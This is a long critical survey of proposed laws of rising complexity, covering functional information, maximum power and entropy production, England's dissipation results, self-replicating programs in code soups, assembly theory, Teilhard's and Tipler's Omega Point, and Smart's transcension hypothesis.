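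Finding graphene would be weak support for the law, because chemists can already grow it from acetylene on suitable surfaces, so ordinary chemistry could explain it. The extra methane would also help form competing compounds, so it is unclear why hydrogen storage would favour graphene in particular. Finding no graphene would not refute the law, because graphene usually needs a metal surface to grow on, which a meteorite supplies in the proposed scenario.

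The ecologist Meredith Root-Bernstein raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that evolution does not drive toward complexity and that simple organisms are everywhere. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) that their law allows most of the universe to stay simple. They believe that atoms and minerals have a limited range of possibilities and that life is perhaps the only known system without such a limit. They also deny that information is an agent that pushes evolution, or that more of it has objective moral value. But they write that the functional information of the biosphere has "clearly increased". This is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and their 2023 paper had called such calculations infeasible for most complex evolving systems.

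In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) criticized physicists, chemists and geologists who claim new principles of evolution while apparently unaware of existing evolutionary theory. The criticism is reasonable here because biologists already had a theory of how selection, mutation and chance interact, and the new law includes no rates for any of them.

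### Maximum power and maximum entropy production

Energy-based proposals avoid the problem of choosing a function. In 1922 the mathematician and chemist Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection increases the total flow of energy through living things, as long as some usable energy and matter remain untapped. An organism that captures spare energy and turns it into offspring will spread, which raises the total flow. Lotka recognized that when the energy supply is fixed, the advantage goes to organisms that use their share efficiently.

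The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed this into a maximum power principle in 1955. In their simplest examples, useful power is proportional to e(1 − e), where e is efficiency. A process that runs very slowly can be highly efficient but delivers little power, while one that runs too fast wastes nearly all its energy. Power peaks at 50 per cent efficiency, and at 90 per cent it is only 36 per cent of that maximum (0.09/0.25).

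Living things don't always settle at that maximum. Some yeasts ferment sugar quickly and wastefully even when oxygen would let them extract far more energy from it. This helps them when neighbours would otherwise take the sugar. When a group of cells has its own supply, cells that use sugar more slowly and efficiently can produce more descendants. Selection favours reproduction, and high power helps with that only in some circumstances. Even where power rises, complexity need not rise with it, as in Bennett's flask of bacteria.

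Maximum entropy production is a similar idea from climate science. In 1975 Garth Paltridge modelled the Earth as a set of latitude zones and asked how much heat the air and oceans carry from the tropics to the poles. This transport produces no entropy if no heat flows, and almost none if so much flows that the temperatures even out, because moving heat between places at the same temperature creates no entropy. Entropy production reaches a maximum somewhere in between, and Paltridge found that this maximum matched the real climate surprisingly well.

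Why it matched remains disputed. Roderick Dewar offered a general derivation in 2003, but critics later found faults in it. Simple versions of the principle also ignore the planet's rotation, which strongly affects how winds carry heat. Ilya Prigogine had shown that, close to equilibrium and under fixed conditions, many systems settle into the state that produces the least entropy. Maximum entropy production is therefore a useful rule for some turbulent flows. It describes heat transport, which can be high even in a structure as simple as a convection roll.

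### What Jeremy England derived

The physicist Jeremy England started from better-established physics. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), he considered a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T. For such a system, a sequence of microscopic events that releases heat Q is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same sequence in reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that almost never runs backward must therefore produce entropy.

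England applied this to a self-replicator that copies itself at rate g and falls apart at rate d. For each copy, the total entropy produced, inside the replicator and in its surroundings, is at least

k ln(g/d)

A fast, durable replicator therefore has a higher minimum heat output than a slow, fragile one. England's example was an RNA molecule that doubles in about an hour and takes about four years to break down. The ratio of these times is about 35,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.5, so copying must release at least 6 to 7 kilocalories of heat per mole if the change in internal entropy is small. The reaction releases about 10, which is fairly close to the limit. DNA lasts tens of millions of years and would have to release about 16, so it could not copy itself at the same speed by the same chemistry.

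This result sets a lower limit on what replication requires. It does not imply that replicators tend to exceed that limit, or that matter tends to form replicators.

England's later idea, dissipation-driven adaptation, comes closer to a claim about direction. Suppose an outside force, such as light or an oscillating field, drives a system that can reach either state A or state B. England and his colleagues showed that the relative probability of the two states depends on the energy of each, how easily the system could return from it to the starting state, and how much work the system absorbs and dissipates on the way there. If the first two factors are about equal for both states, and the work does not fluctuate too much, the system is more likely to reach the state whose path absorbed more work.

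Popular accounts often drop these conditions and conclude that matter seeks to dissipate more energy. Effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological development, later drew on that reading for its politics. But energy barriers can easily outweigh the effect of absorbed work. Life has not arisen on the Moon, although it receives about as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth.

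The result also concerns the path to a state, not how much energy the state goes on to dissipate. A wineglass shattered by a singer's note absorbs a lot of energy from the sound, but the fragments absorb hardly any and are no more complex than the glass. In experiments that England and others published in 2021, groups of small flapping robots tended to settle into orderly motions in which the driving produced the least random movement. Driven matter can thus become organized in ways that reduce its response to the drive.

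### Self-replicating programs from random code

These questions are in some ways easier to study in computer experiments than in chemistry, because researchers can record every event. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a virtual "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Of the 256 possible byte values, only ten were instructions, for moving, copying, adding, subtracting and looping. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and separated the halves again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers did not score programs or reward them for any result.

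In many runs a program that could copy itself onto its partner eventually took over. The researchers detected this partly by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes do. They performed 1,000 runs of each of four kinds:

| Type of run | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, 0.024% mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed pairing pattern | 16,000 | about 50% |
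| Random start, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| One hand-written replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The short runs make it unlikely that most replicators were present at the start. Only about a fifth of lone replicators take over, so three takeovers in 1,000 runs suggest that around 14 of the soups contained one at or near the beginning. Replicators also arose in runs without mutation, so they don't need random changes to the bytes. The authors concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and interact.

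Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. They also arose with the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. With SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the researchers saw none arise from random code, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. SUBLEQ can still support replicators, since a working one often took over quickly when the researchers added it to the soup.

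A follow-up by some of the same researchers weakened the conclusion about interaction. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognizes a replicator when it first appears, before it has spread. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after an average of 5 million programs had been tested, while drawing programs at random took 29 million. But when the researchers made half the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000. Also favouring one especially useful byte value reduced this to 94,000, about one fifty-third of the number for interacting programs.

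The comparison is not entirely fair, because those improved odds came from people who knew which bytes were useful, while the soup began with uniform bytes. With uniform bytes, random mutation at rates similar to the soup's did far worse, taking 200 million programs or more. With the favoured bytes, however, it beat the soup even at the lowest mutation rate tested. Interaction is therefore a moderately good way to find replicators in this system, but the initial mix of bytes can matter more. Replicators still need interaction to spread from one program to another.

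### Merging and the step to AI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who co-wrote both papers, built a much larger argument on the 2024 experiments in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life is computational from the start and that complexity grows mainly by symbiogenesis, the merging of separate replicators into a larger one. The classic example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food, whose ancestor was a free-living bacterium. In his account, short pieces of copying code in the soup combine into longer programs in the same way. He says later mergers produced complex cells, multicellular bodies and societies, and that AI continues the process by joining human and machine intelligence into a larger whole.

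Merging explains complexity better than selection by small changes in one respect, because two working parts can combine into a new structure in one step. It also explains why complex systems often contain simpler ones that once lived alone. But mergers can also simplify the parts. Human mitochondria, for example, have kept only 37 genes.

In their 2026 experiments, Knierim and colleagues also directly tested the role of merging. They tracked mergers, in which code fragments that had never been copied together were first copied as a single piece, and cancelled interactions that built up too many layers of mergers. Unless the limit was so strict that it prevented all copying, replicators still appeared with only a modest delay, but they no longer took over the soup. The researchers concluded that replicators can arise without this kind of building from parts. They also no longer regard interaction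 in this soup as a good model of how organisms exchange genes.

The extension to AI depends on an analogy. Programs in the soup spread by overwriting their neighbours, while AI systems spread because people choose to build and use them and companies copy them for commercial reasons. People and machines may well become more dependent on each other, but an experiment on 64-byte programs does not show how likely that is.

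### Assembly theory as a rival measure

Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin propose a measure, the assembly index, that can be calculated without choosing a function. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if pieces already made can be reused. The word BANANA takes four steps from its letters: make NA, join two copies to make NANA, make BA, and join BA to NANA. In assembly theory, many copies of an object with a high index count as evidence of selection, because chance alone would rarely produce an object that takes so many steps more than once. Cronin's group reported in 2021 that, among the samples they tested, only those from living things contained molecules with an index above about 15.

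Hazen and several others who proposed the functional information law have challenged that threshold. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* argues that some large clusters of atoms in minerals, which form without life, are as complex as large biological molecules. Critics responded that only experimentally measured indices can settle the threshold, and Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) continued the dispute in their *Reply*. Other researchers have argued that the index is closely related to familiar methods of data compression. Whatever its value for detecting life, the index measures the result of a history and does not explain why complexity must increase.

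### Laws, mechanisms and redescriptions

| Proposal | What it is | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing functional information | Close to a mathematical truth when the function is specified; a redescription when "function" only means lasting | Selection must succeed in improving performance |
| Maximum power | A mechanism | Unused energy that organisms can turn into offspring |
| Maximum entropy production | A rule of thumb for some flows | No agreed general condition |
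| England's limit on replication | A consequence of established physical law | Surroundings at a fixed temperature |
| Dissipation-driven adaptation | A mechanism | Similar energies and barriers, and small fluctuations in work |
| Replicators from random code | A demonstrated mechanism | A language with short replicators, and interaction so that they can spread |
| Symbiogenesis as the path to AI | A mechanism in biology, an analogy for AI | Parts that work better together than apart |
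| Assembly theory | A measure | Reliable measurement of the index |

England's limit has the best claim to being a law, but it does not include complexity. The law of increasing functional information does, but it applies only where selection is already operating, and it does not predict where selection will start or how long it will last.

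## The Omega Point of Teilhard de Chardin and Tipler

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, believed that the universe evolves toward a final state of maximal complexity and consciousness, which he called the Omega Point. None of the proposals above gives the rise of complexity an end point. The Catholic Church blocked publication of his major works during his lifetime, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Omega Point* entry notes. The best known, *The Phenomenon of Man*, came out in French in 1955 and in English in 1959. The physicist Frank Tipler later recast the idea as a cosmological theory with predictions that astronomers and particle physicists could check.

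### Teilhard's argument

Teilhard began by defining complexity in *Life and the Planets*, a wartime lecture. He called a thing more complex if it has more elements and those elements are more tightly organized. He counted atoms, molecules, cells and organisms as true units, but considered a heap of sand, the Earth and the stars only aggregates, however large. His scale ran from the 92 natural elements through large molecules such as haemoglobin to viruses, cells and organisms. Even duckweed, a tiny floating plant, has about 4 × 10^20 atoms. Things higher on the scale appeared later in history, so he read the scale as a record of the direction in which matter develops.

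Teilhard next proposed a law of complexity and consciousness, under which the two rise together. He thought that even molecules have a faint inner side, too slight for anyone to notice. In anything with more than about a million atoms, he argued, the number of atoms matters less than the links between them, which nobody can count. He therefore used the law to judge an animal's complexity by its consciousness, and judged its consciousness by the development of its nervous system. This method puts human beings at the top, but it also means that no animal could be a counterexample to the law. Solis's complaint that Chaisson never compared energy rate density with an independent measure applies equally here.

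In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), Teilhard argued that humans changed the course of evolution. Earlier lineages separated and specialized, but humans can reflect on their thoughts and share them, so their branches grow together instead of splitting into new species. He called the resulting layer of shared thought around the Earth the noosphere. (Vernadsky used the same word for a stage in the planet's history.) In Teilhard's account, education and tradition serve as the noosphere's heredity, and its machines increasingly form one connected mechanism. He saw radio, television, electronic computers and organized research as the beginnings of its brain. He even welcomed unemployment caused by machines, because it freed people to do research.

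The Earth's limited surface drives this process. As the population grows and communications improve, people cannot avoid one another, and the pressure forces them to organize. Teilhard suggested that on an Earth that kept growing, life might never have got beyond single cells. But crowding explains only why people have more contact, and contact can also produce rivalry or a stable balance between separate states. Teilhard saw the world war as a crisis of birth. He thought it too early to judge the totalitarian states, and blamed any failures on the clumsy way they had applied unification, not on unification itself.

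Teilhard then argued that growing unanimity is a process of convergence and that, because "every cone has an apex", humanity must eventually reach a single focus of shared reflection, perhaps after several million years. Comparing the process to a cone assumes that the convergence will be completed, which is what he needed to show. Agreement among people could just as well level off long before they formed a single mind.

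Finally, Teilhard argued that Omega must be more than a future condition of humanity. He thought that force would produce only an ant-hill, so people have to unite through love, and that love on this scale requires a personal centre to which everyone is drawn. He also thought that people would lose the will to continue if they foresaw the extinction of everything they had achieved. He concluded that evolution must be irreversible, and that Omega must already exist and draw minds toward itself. The argument about extinction shows at most that people need hope, which is not evidence that what they hope for will happen.

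### Medawar's review and the theological defence

In a 1961 review of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, the biologist Peter Medawar accused him of systematically cheating with words. Teilhard presented the book as purely a scientific treatise, yet he used terms such as energy, force and dimension as metaphors while relying on the authority of their scientific meanings. The clearest case is his division of energy into "tangential" energy, which physicists measure, and "radial" energy, a spiritual kind that increases with complexity. Medawar could not tell whether consciousness was supposed to be radial energy, a manifestation of it or a consequence of it. No instrument detects radial energy, so nobody can test whether it has increased.

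Medawar also found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main axis. Teilhard took the growth of brains as proof of one, and in *From the Pre-Human to the Ultra-Human* he argued that the Earth had never had so much highly organized nervous tissue. But he set plants aside because they have no nervous system. Medawar's sarcastic summary was that every line of evolution leads to bigger brains except the lines that don't. He suggested replacing radial energy with information, since a fertilized human egg carries richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. This idea resembles functional information and requires no spiritual force.

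A reader who takes the work as theology can accept most of this criticism, because the fossil record then illustrates a belief about God's purpose and does not have to prove it. In a note printed with the 1947 essay, the Jesuit Pierre Charles wrote that it would be absurd to treat the incarnation of Christ as a postulate of science, but that it has a place in the plan of the universe. *The Significance of Teilhard de Chardin*, a Catholic review, reports the suggestion that Teilhard's vision came by intuition when he was a boy, and probably not from his scientific work. *The Cosmo-Mystic* explains that Teilhard identified the Omega of evolution with the Christ of revelation.

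This defence is consistent, but it gives up Teilhard's claim to be writing science. It also leaves people who do not share his faith, including his secular successors, with no reason to expect an Omega Point.

### From consciousness to computation

In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart (2008) found that many transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, work with Teilhard's ideas without knowing their origin. He traced these ideas through *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by the cosmologist John Barrow and Tipler, to the roboticist Hans Moravec and, in a weaker form, the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

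Steinhart modernized Teilhard's system by replacing consciousness with computation and using Bennett's logical depth as the measure of complexity. The noosphere then becomes a planetary computer. He defined one computer as more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but not vice versa. This definition is clearer than radial energy, but any two general-purpose computers can simulate each other given enough memory and time, so it mostly ranks real machines by their memory. It also leaves out the inner experience that mattered most to Teilhard.

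Barrow and Tipler added the Final Anthropic Principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. Tipler defended the principle partly by arguing that it is beautiful and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be correct. Steinhart called this argument very weak. In his view, evidence about technology can show that a future superintelligence has some probability, but not that it is inevitable.

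Teilhard and Tipler also differ greatly. Teilhard considered expansion through space but regarded it as a dead end, because he expected minds to leave their material form. Tipler's theory, however, requires life to take control of matter on a cosmic scale.

### Infinite computation in a finite time

Tipler's Omega Point depends on a universe that stops expanding and collapses. *The Beginning and the End* quotes the physicist David Deutsch's description of such a universe as finite in space and time, but with unlimited memory, energy and steps of computation. The idea sounds contradictory, but a simple series shows that the mathematics is sound. Suppose the first step of a computation takes half a second, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on:

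1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1

After n steps the total time is 1 − 1/2^n seconds, which never exceeds one second however many steps there are. Beings whose thoughts ran on such a computer could have infinitely many experiences before the end.

The difficulty is energy. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change into a clearly different state, about h/4E, where h is Planck's constant and E is the available energy, so halving the time doubles the minimum energy. By step 200, the computer would need nearly as much energy as the Sun emits in a second, and by step 350 it would need more than the mass-energy of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

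Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, identifies gravity as the source of this energy. A closed universe has finite volume but no edge, like a three-dimensional version of the surface of a sphere. Its negative gravitational energy exactly balances the positive energy of its matter and radiation. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes more negative without limit, so the positive energy can grow without limit while the total stays at zero.

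Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) explains how life could use some of the energy of a collapsing universe. If the universe contracts faster in one direction than in another, light travelling in the faster direction gains more energy. For example, if the universe halves in size along one axis and keeps its size along another, light travelling along the first axis doubles in energy, while light along the second stays the same. The resulting temperature difference can run an engine, much as the difference between steam and cold water does in a power station.

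Before this happens, life must spread through the universe. Tipler expects self-copying probes to do this, and estimates that at a tenth of the speed of light they could cover the galaxy within a few million years. Life must then steer the collapse. Ordinarily, the collapse would leave event horizons, which would divide the universe into regions that could not exchange signals, so life in different regions could not work together. Tipler proposes that life nudge the contraction so that light can travel all the way around the universe, first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. He also expects the computers of the far future to simulate everyone who has ever lived, which he identifies with the resurrection of the dead.

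### Why Tipler thinks it must happen

Tipler claims that the laws of physics require this outcome as well as permitting it. His 2007 argument has three steps:

1. Quantum mechanics does not allow information to disappear. Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole would destroy information if it evaporated completely, as black holes would in a universe that expanded forever. The universe must therefore collapse first.
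2. If the collapse produced event horizons, a quantum limit on how much information a region can hold would force the universe's entropy toward zero, in violation of the second law. So there can be no event horizons, and this in turn requires a closed universe.
3. A collapse without event horizons is almost infinitely improbable unless something steers it. Life must therefore survive to do the steering.

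The astronomer Martin Rees objected to the first step, saying that he and many other physicists do not accept Hawking's proof. His objection has grown stronger because calculations since 2019 suggest that information escapes in the radiation from an evaporating black hole. The third step is weak even if the first two are correct, because people usually reject a theory that requires an almost impossible event rather than conclude that someone will arrange the event.

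### The predictions and the measurements

Tipler's 1994 book took the unusual risk of giving numbers:

| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the universe | Closed | Flat within the error, which is well under 1 per cent; slight closure remains possible |
| Hubble constant (present expansion rate) | At most 45 km/s per megaparsec | About 67 to 73, depending on the method |
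| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV |

The Higgs prediction is wrong by nearly five times its stated error. The low Hubble constant suited the kind of universe Tipler had in mind. If matter alone controls the expansion and the density is close to the value that makes space flat, the age of the universe is about two-thirds of the inverse of the Hubble constant. A constant of 45 gives an age of 14.5 billion years, but 70 gives only 9.3 billion, less than the age of the oldest stars. In 1998, two teams resolved this conflict without a low Hubble constant. They found that distant supernovae were fainter than expected, which showed that the expansion had been speeding up. This makes the universe older than the simple formula implies.

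Physicists call the cause of the acceleration dark energy. If its density stays constant as matter thins out, the expansion never stops. Steinhart concluded that the evidence appears to refute the Barrow–Tipler theory.

Tipler replied that he had predicted an acceleration, though only during the collapse. He attributes the current acceleration to the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. In his account, the excess of matter over antimatter keeps this field slightly above its lowest energy, and the extra energy drives the acceleration. He expects future civilizations to convert matter entirely into energy for fuel, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium converts only 0.7 per cent of its mass. As the matter disappears, he argues, the field will settle to its lowest energy, the acceleration will end and the universe will collapse.

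The Standard Model of particle physics allows matter to disappear in this way, but so rarely at ordinary temperatures that nobody has observed it. Tipler himself says most cosmologists doubt that the reverse process produced most of the matter in the universe.

His plan also needs help from other civilizations. He estimates that the accelerating expansion of the universe would limit our descendants' reach to about 10 billion light-years, but the matter has to disappear everywhere. He concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region of that size, but the only support for this conclusion is the theory that requires it.

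### Dark energy that changes

New measurements have reopened the question of whether dark energy is constant. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, combined its data with observations of supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang. The combined data favoured dark energy that has recently been weakening, at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations depending on the set of supernovae. Physicists usually require five for a discovery. The Dark Energy Survey team then recalibrated the supernovae behind the highest figure, which fell to 3.2. The odds of such a result arising by chance rose from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 700. In January 2026 the same survey found that its alternative model of dark energy fitted six years of galaxy data no better than the standard model.

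Weakening dark energy would not by itself cause a collapse. The expansion rate H follows the equation

H² = (8πG/3)ρ − kc²/a²

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, ρ is the average density of everything in the universe, and a is its size relative to some reference. The number k is positive if the universe is closed and zero if it is flat. Collapse can begin only when H reaches zero. In a flat universe this requires ρ to reach zero, so something must contribute negative energy. The formula that DESI fitted to its data keeps dark energy positive. Extended into the future, it gives a flat universe that expands ever more slowly but never turns back.

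Some models do include the negative energy. In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye combined a very light particle field, called an axion, with a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space. In their best fit, the constant is negative, and the universe would start to contract in about 11 billion years and end in about 20 billion, at an age of 33 billion. But the data constrain only the past, and the collapse depends on the model's assumption about what dark energy is. There is no direct evidence that the universe will recollapse, but it remains possible, so this issue alone does not rule out Tipler's theory.

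### What a recollapse would not supply

Even this model would not produce the collapse that Tipler needs. A flat universe can collapse, but his argument requires a closed one. If the universe is closed, current limits on its curvature put its far side at least about 800 billion light-years away. In the remaining 20 billion years, light from the Earth could cover only a few tens of billions of light-years, measured in today's distances, so life could not spread through the whole universe in time.

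Removing the event horizons is a separate requirement. In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), Tipler cites a result by the physicist Malcolm MacCallum that closed universes ending in a single point have "measure zero" among the possible starting conditions, which means a randomly chosen universe would have zero probability of ending this way. Tipler relies on life to overcome these odds, and accepts that it would need to intervene infinitely many times. He also argues in his work on intelligent life that the speed of light makes it impossible to govern even one galaxy. If so, it is hard to see how civilizations could coordinate to steer a universe.

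The computer would also need to run on some structure other than atoms or nuclei that could store information in the rising heat, because atoms and then nuclei break apart as the temperature climbs. In the halving example, the infinitely many steps from the 144th onward are all shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds. Physicists have no tested theory of how space and time behave on that scale.

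A recollapse could supply energy for the simulations, but the resurrection also depends on the final civilization wanting to run them. In his version of the argument, Steinhart assumes that an advanced civilization would simulate earlier ones out of moral duty and a desire to know everything.

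## The hypothesis that advanced civilizations turn inward

In *The transcension hypothesis*, a 2012 paper in *Acta Astronautica*, the futurist John Smart argues that every sufficiently advanced civilization moves into ever smaller and denser machines, and finally into something like a black hole, where nobody outside can see it. Tipler's theory, by contrast, requires life to spread through the whole universe.

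Smart offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, since the galaxy is old enough for other civilizations to have reached Earth. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), treats Smart's idea as a variation on the oldest solution, which came from the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Tsiolkovsky posed the paradox before Fermi did, and suggested that older species had become something humans would not recognize as a civilization.

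### A universe that develops like an embryo

Smart starts from evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how organisms' development and evolution affect each other. He distinguishes evolutionary processes, which are creative and unpredictable, from developmental ones, which reach the same result each time. Identical twins, for example, have different fingerprints and lead different lives, but both go through puberty and old age. Two stars of the same type also pass through the same stages.

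He thinks the universe combines both kinds of process. Each civilization would have its own history, art and science, but all would go through the same few stages: life, technology, machine intelligence and transcension.

The two are hard to tell apart. Biologists know that puberty is developmental because they have seen it in many individuals. But only one technological civilization is known, and it is still changing, so nobody can yet tell which parts of its history would happen in every civilization.

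### Smaller instead of larger

Smart's main evidence that advanced civilizations turn inward is a trend he calls STEM compression, in which each unit of computation or adaptation needs less space, time, energy and matter as technology improves. Computing has fit this trend so far. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd noted that the area needed to store one bit had shrunk from about a square centimetre to a square micrometre in fifty years, a factor of 10^8. But Lloyd also called such progress a law of human ingenuity, not of nature, and expected it to end.

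Two scales express the choice between growing and shrinking. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the energy they control: that of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). John Barrow, Tipler's co-author, proposed a scale in 1998 that runs the other way. Universe Today lists its levels, shown here with rough sizes:

| Barrow type | What the civilization can manipulate | Rough size (metres) |
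|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size | 1 |
| II-minus | Genes | 10^−7 |
| III-minus | Molecules | 10^−9 |
| IV-minus | Atoms | 10^−10 |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | 10^−15 |
| VI-minus | Quarks and other elementary particles | below 10^−18 |
| Omega-minus | Space and time | 10^−35 |

People can already edit genes and move single atoms. They can smash nuclei together but cannot build machines from them. The last step on the scale covers some 17 orders of magnitude, and nobody knows of any structure in that range that could serve as a machine part.

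The two scales are also compatible. STEM compression is about the resources used per unit of activity, and a civilization can reduce those and still grow. If a new computer needs half the energy per operation and people run four times as many operations, total energy use doubles. In Chaisson's figures, energy use per person rose about fiftyfold between hunter-gatherers and today's most energy-intensive countries, even though many devices became far more efficient.

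### Why black holes

Smart regards black holes as the natural end of this process because they might be ideal for computing, harvesting energy, travelling forward in time, meeting other civilizations and producing new universes.

The argument from energy is the strongest. Roger Penrose showed that a rotating black hole can give up some of its rotational energy. In principle, this could be as much as 29 per cent of its total mass-energy, about forty times the share that hydrogen fusion releases. But a civilization could use that energy for starships as easily as for computers.

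Clocks run slowly near a black hole, so a civilization could travel into the future by living there, but its computers would slow down too. At a distance from the centre of a non-rotating black hole 1 per cent greater than the radius of the horizon, one year passes for every ten years far away. Computers there would therefore do only a tenth as much work as identical computers far away.

Smart suggests that civilizations could eventually merge when their black holes do, and compare what each has learned. This could happen only among galaxies that gravity holds together, because the expansion of the universe carries the others apart. Most civilizations would therefore never meet this way.

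### One kilogram at the limits of physics

Lloyd's paper makes it possible to check the claim about computing. He asked how much a one-kilogram computer could do if nothing but the laws of physics limited it. The quantum limit that constrains Tipler's computer applies here too, and it gives a maximum speed of

2E / πħ operations per second

where E is the computer's energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all the mass is available as energy, E is mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules. Memory has a separate limit, which depends on how many distinct states the matter can be in.

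| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 10^40 | about 10^25 |
| Pure energy in a one-litre box | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 |

Compressing the computer into a black hole does not increase its speed, which depends only on energy, and reduces its memory by a factor of more than 500 trillion. The advantage is that a signal can cross the black hole in about the time a bit takes to flip. In the one-litre computer, the crossing takes about 10^10 times as long as a flip, so the parts have to work mostly on their own. A black hole would therefore suit a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one, but it would not help with work that many parts can share.

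A one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, and Lloyd estimates that it could perform at most about 10^32 operations in that time. The computer made of ordinary matter would do as many in ten billionths of a second and could then keep running. Lloyd does not present any of these machines as practical. The one-litre version would be a plasma at nearly a billion degrees, and just removing its errors could take about as much power as the Sun emits.

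A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. By Lloyd's formulas, one with the mass of the Sun would last well over 10^60 years and store about 10^77 bits. But each bit would change only about 7,000 times a second, while a present-day transistor can switch billions of times. Anyone outside would also have to read the result of a computation from the faint radiation that the black hole gives off as it evaporates, if information escapes in that radiation at all.

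*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* also accounts for the limit gravity places on the accuracy of clocks, which lowers the maximum for a one-kilogram black hole to about 10^47 operations per second. With either maximum, density helps with one kind of computation but greatly reduces memory, so black holes are not the best destination for every civilization.

### What astronomers should see

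Smart also gives a reason for civilizations not to send messages or probes before they disappear. The distances are too great for conversation, so any message would be one-way and would make its receivers more like the sender. Civilizations would then have less to learn from one another when they finally met. Smart believes that intelligence grows more ethical with complexity, and he thinks that advanced civilizations might therefore forbid such messages.

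His paper makes three main predictions:

- Radio and television signals that leak from a young civilization should stop, without exception, as it turns inward.
- Planets with signs of life should be much rarer in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where the oldest civilizations would have arisen.
- Any engineering visible from a distance should be brief or subtle, and limited to small parts of a few galaxies.

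Finding a civilization that had emitted detectable signals for millions of years, or one that had rebuilt a whole galaxy, would count heavily against the hypothesis. Confirming it is harder, because each prediction has a more ordinary explanation. The astronomer Abraham Loeb told Universe Today that the Earth is already emitting less radio as cables replace powerful transmitters, a change that can be explained without black holes. Supernovae are more frequent toward the centre of the galaxy and could make life rarer there. A 2015 search of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization had clearly turned most of the starlight into waste heat, but the result would be the same if there were no other civilizations in the universe.

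Vidal, who works with Smart, suggests looking for civilizations that feed on stars. According to *SETI* (2023), an article on the site Centauri Dreams, such a civilization might be indistinguishable from an X-ray binary, a pair in which a black hole or neutron star pulls gas from a companion star. Astronomers already explain X-ray binaries without invoking intelligence, so finding more of them would not be evidence for Smart's view.

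### One exception is enough

Even if most civilizations turn inward, the galaxy stays quiet only if nearly all of them do. Suppose 1,000 civilizations have arisen and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of expanding visibly. The chance that none expands is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Civilizations also contain factions, and a single group with self-copying probes could start an expansion that the majority did not want. Its descendants would soon outnumber those who stayed at home.

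*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that a civilization could turn inward and still expand. It could do most of its computing at home and use few resources to send probes and archives to nearby stars as backups. According to the paper, this expansion would probably be hard to detect, which would explain why we see no sign of other civilizations even if none have left the universe.

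Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, reaches a conclusion closer to Smart's. He sees technology as a support for limited minds and argues that a mind with unlimited memory, senses and processing power would have no use for it. But Lloyd's limits apply to any mind made of matter. A mind that wanted more memory would need more matter, energy or space, which would give it a reason to expand. Vinn also treats the absence of detected signals as evidence that civilizations have matured, but we would also detect no signals if there were no other civilizations.

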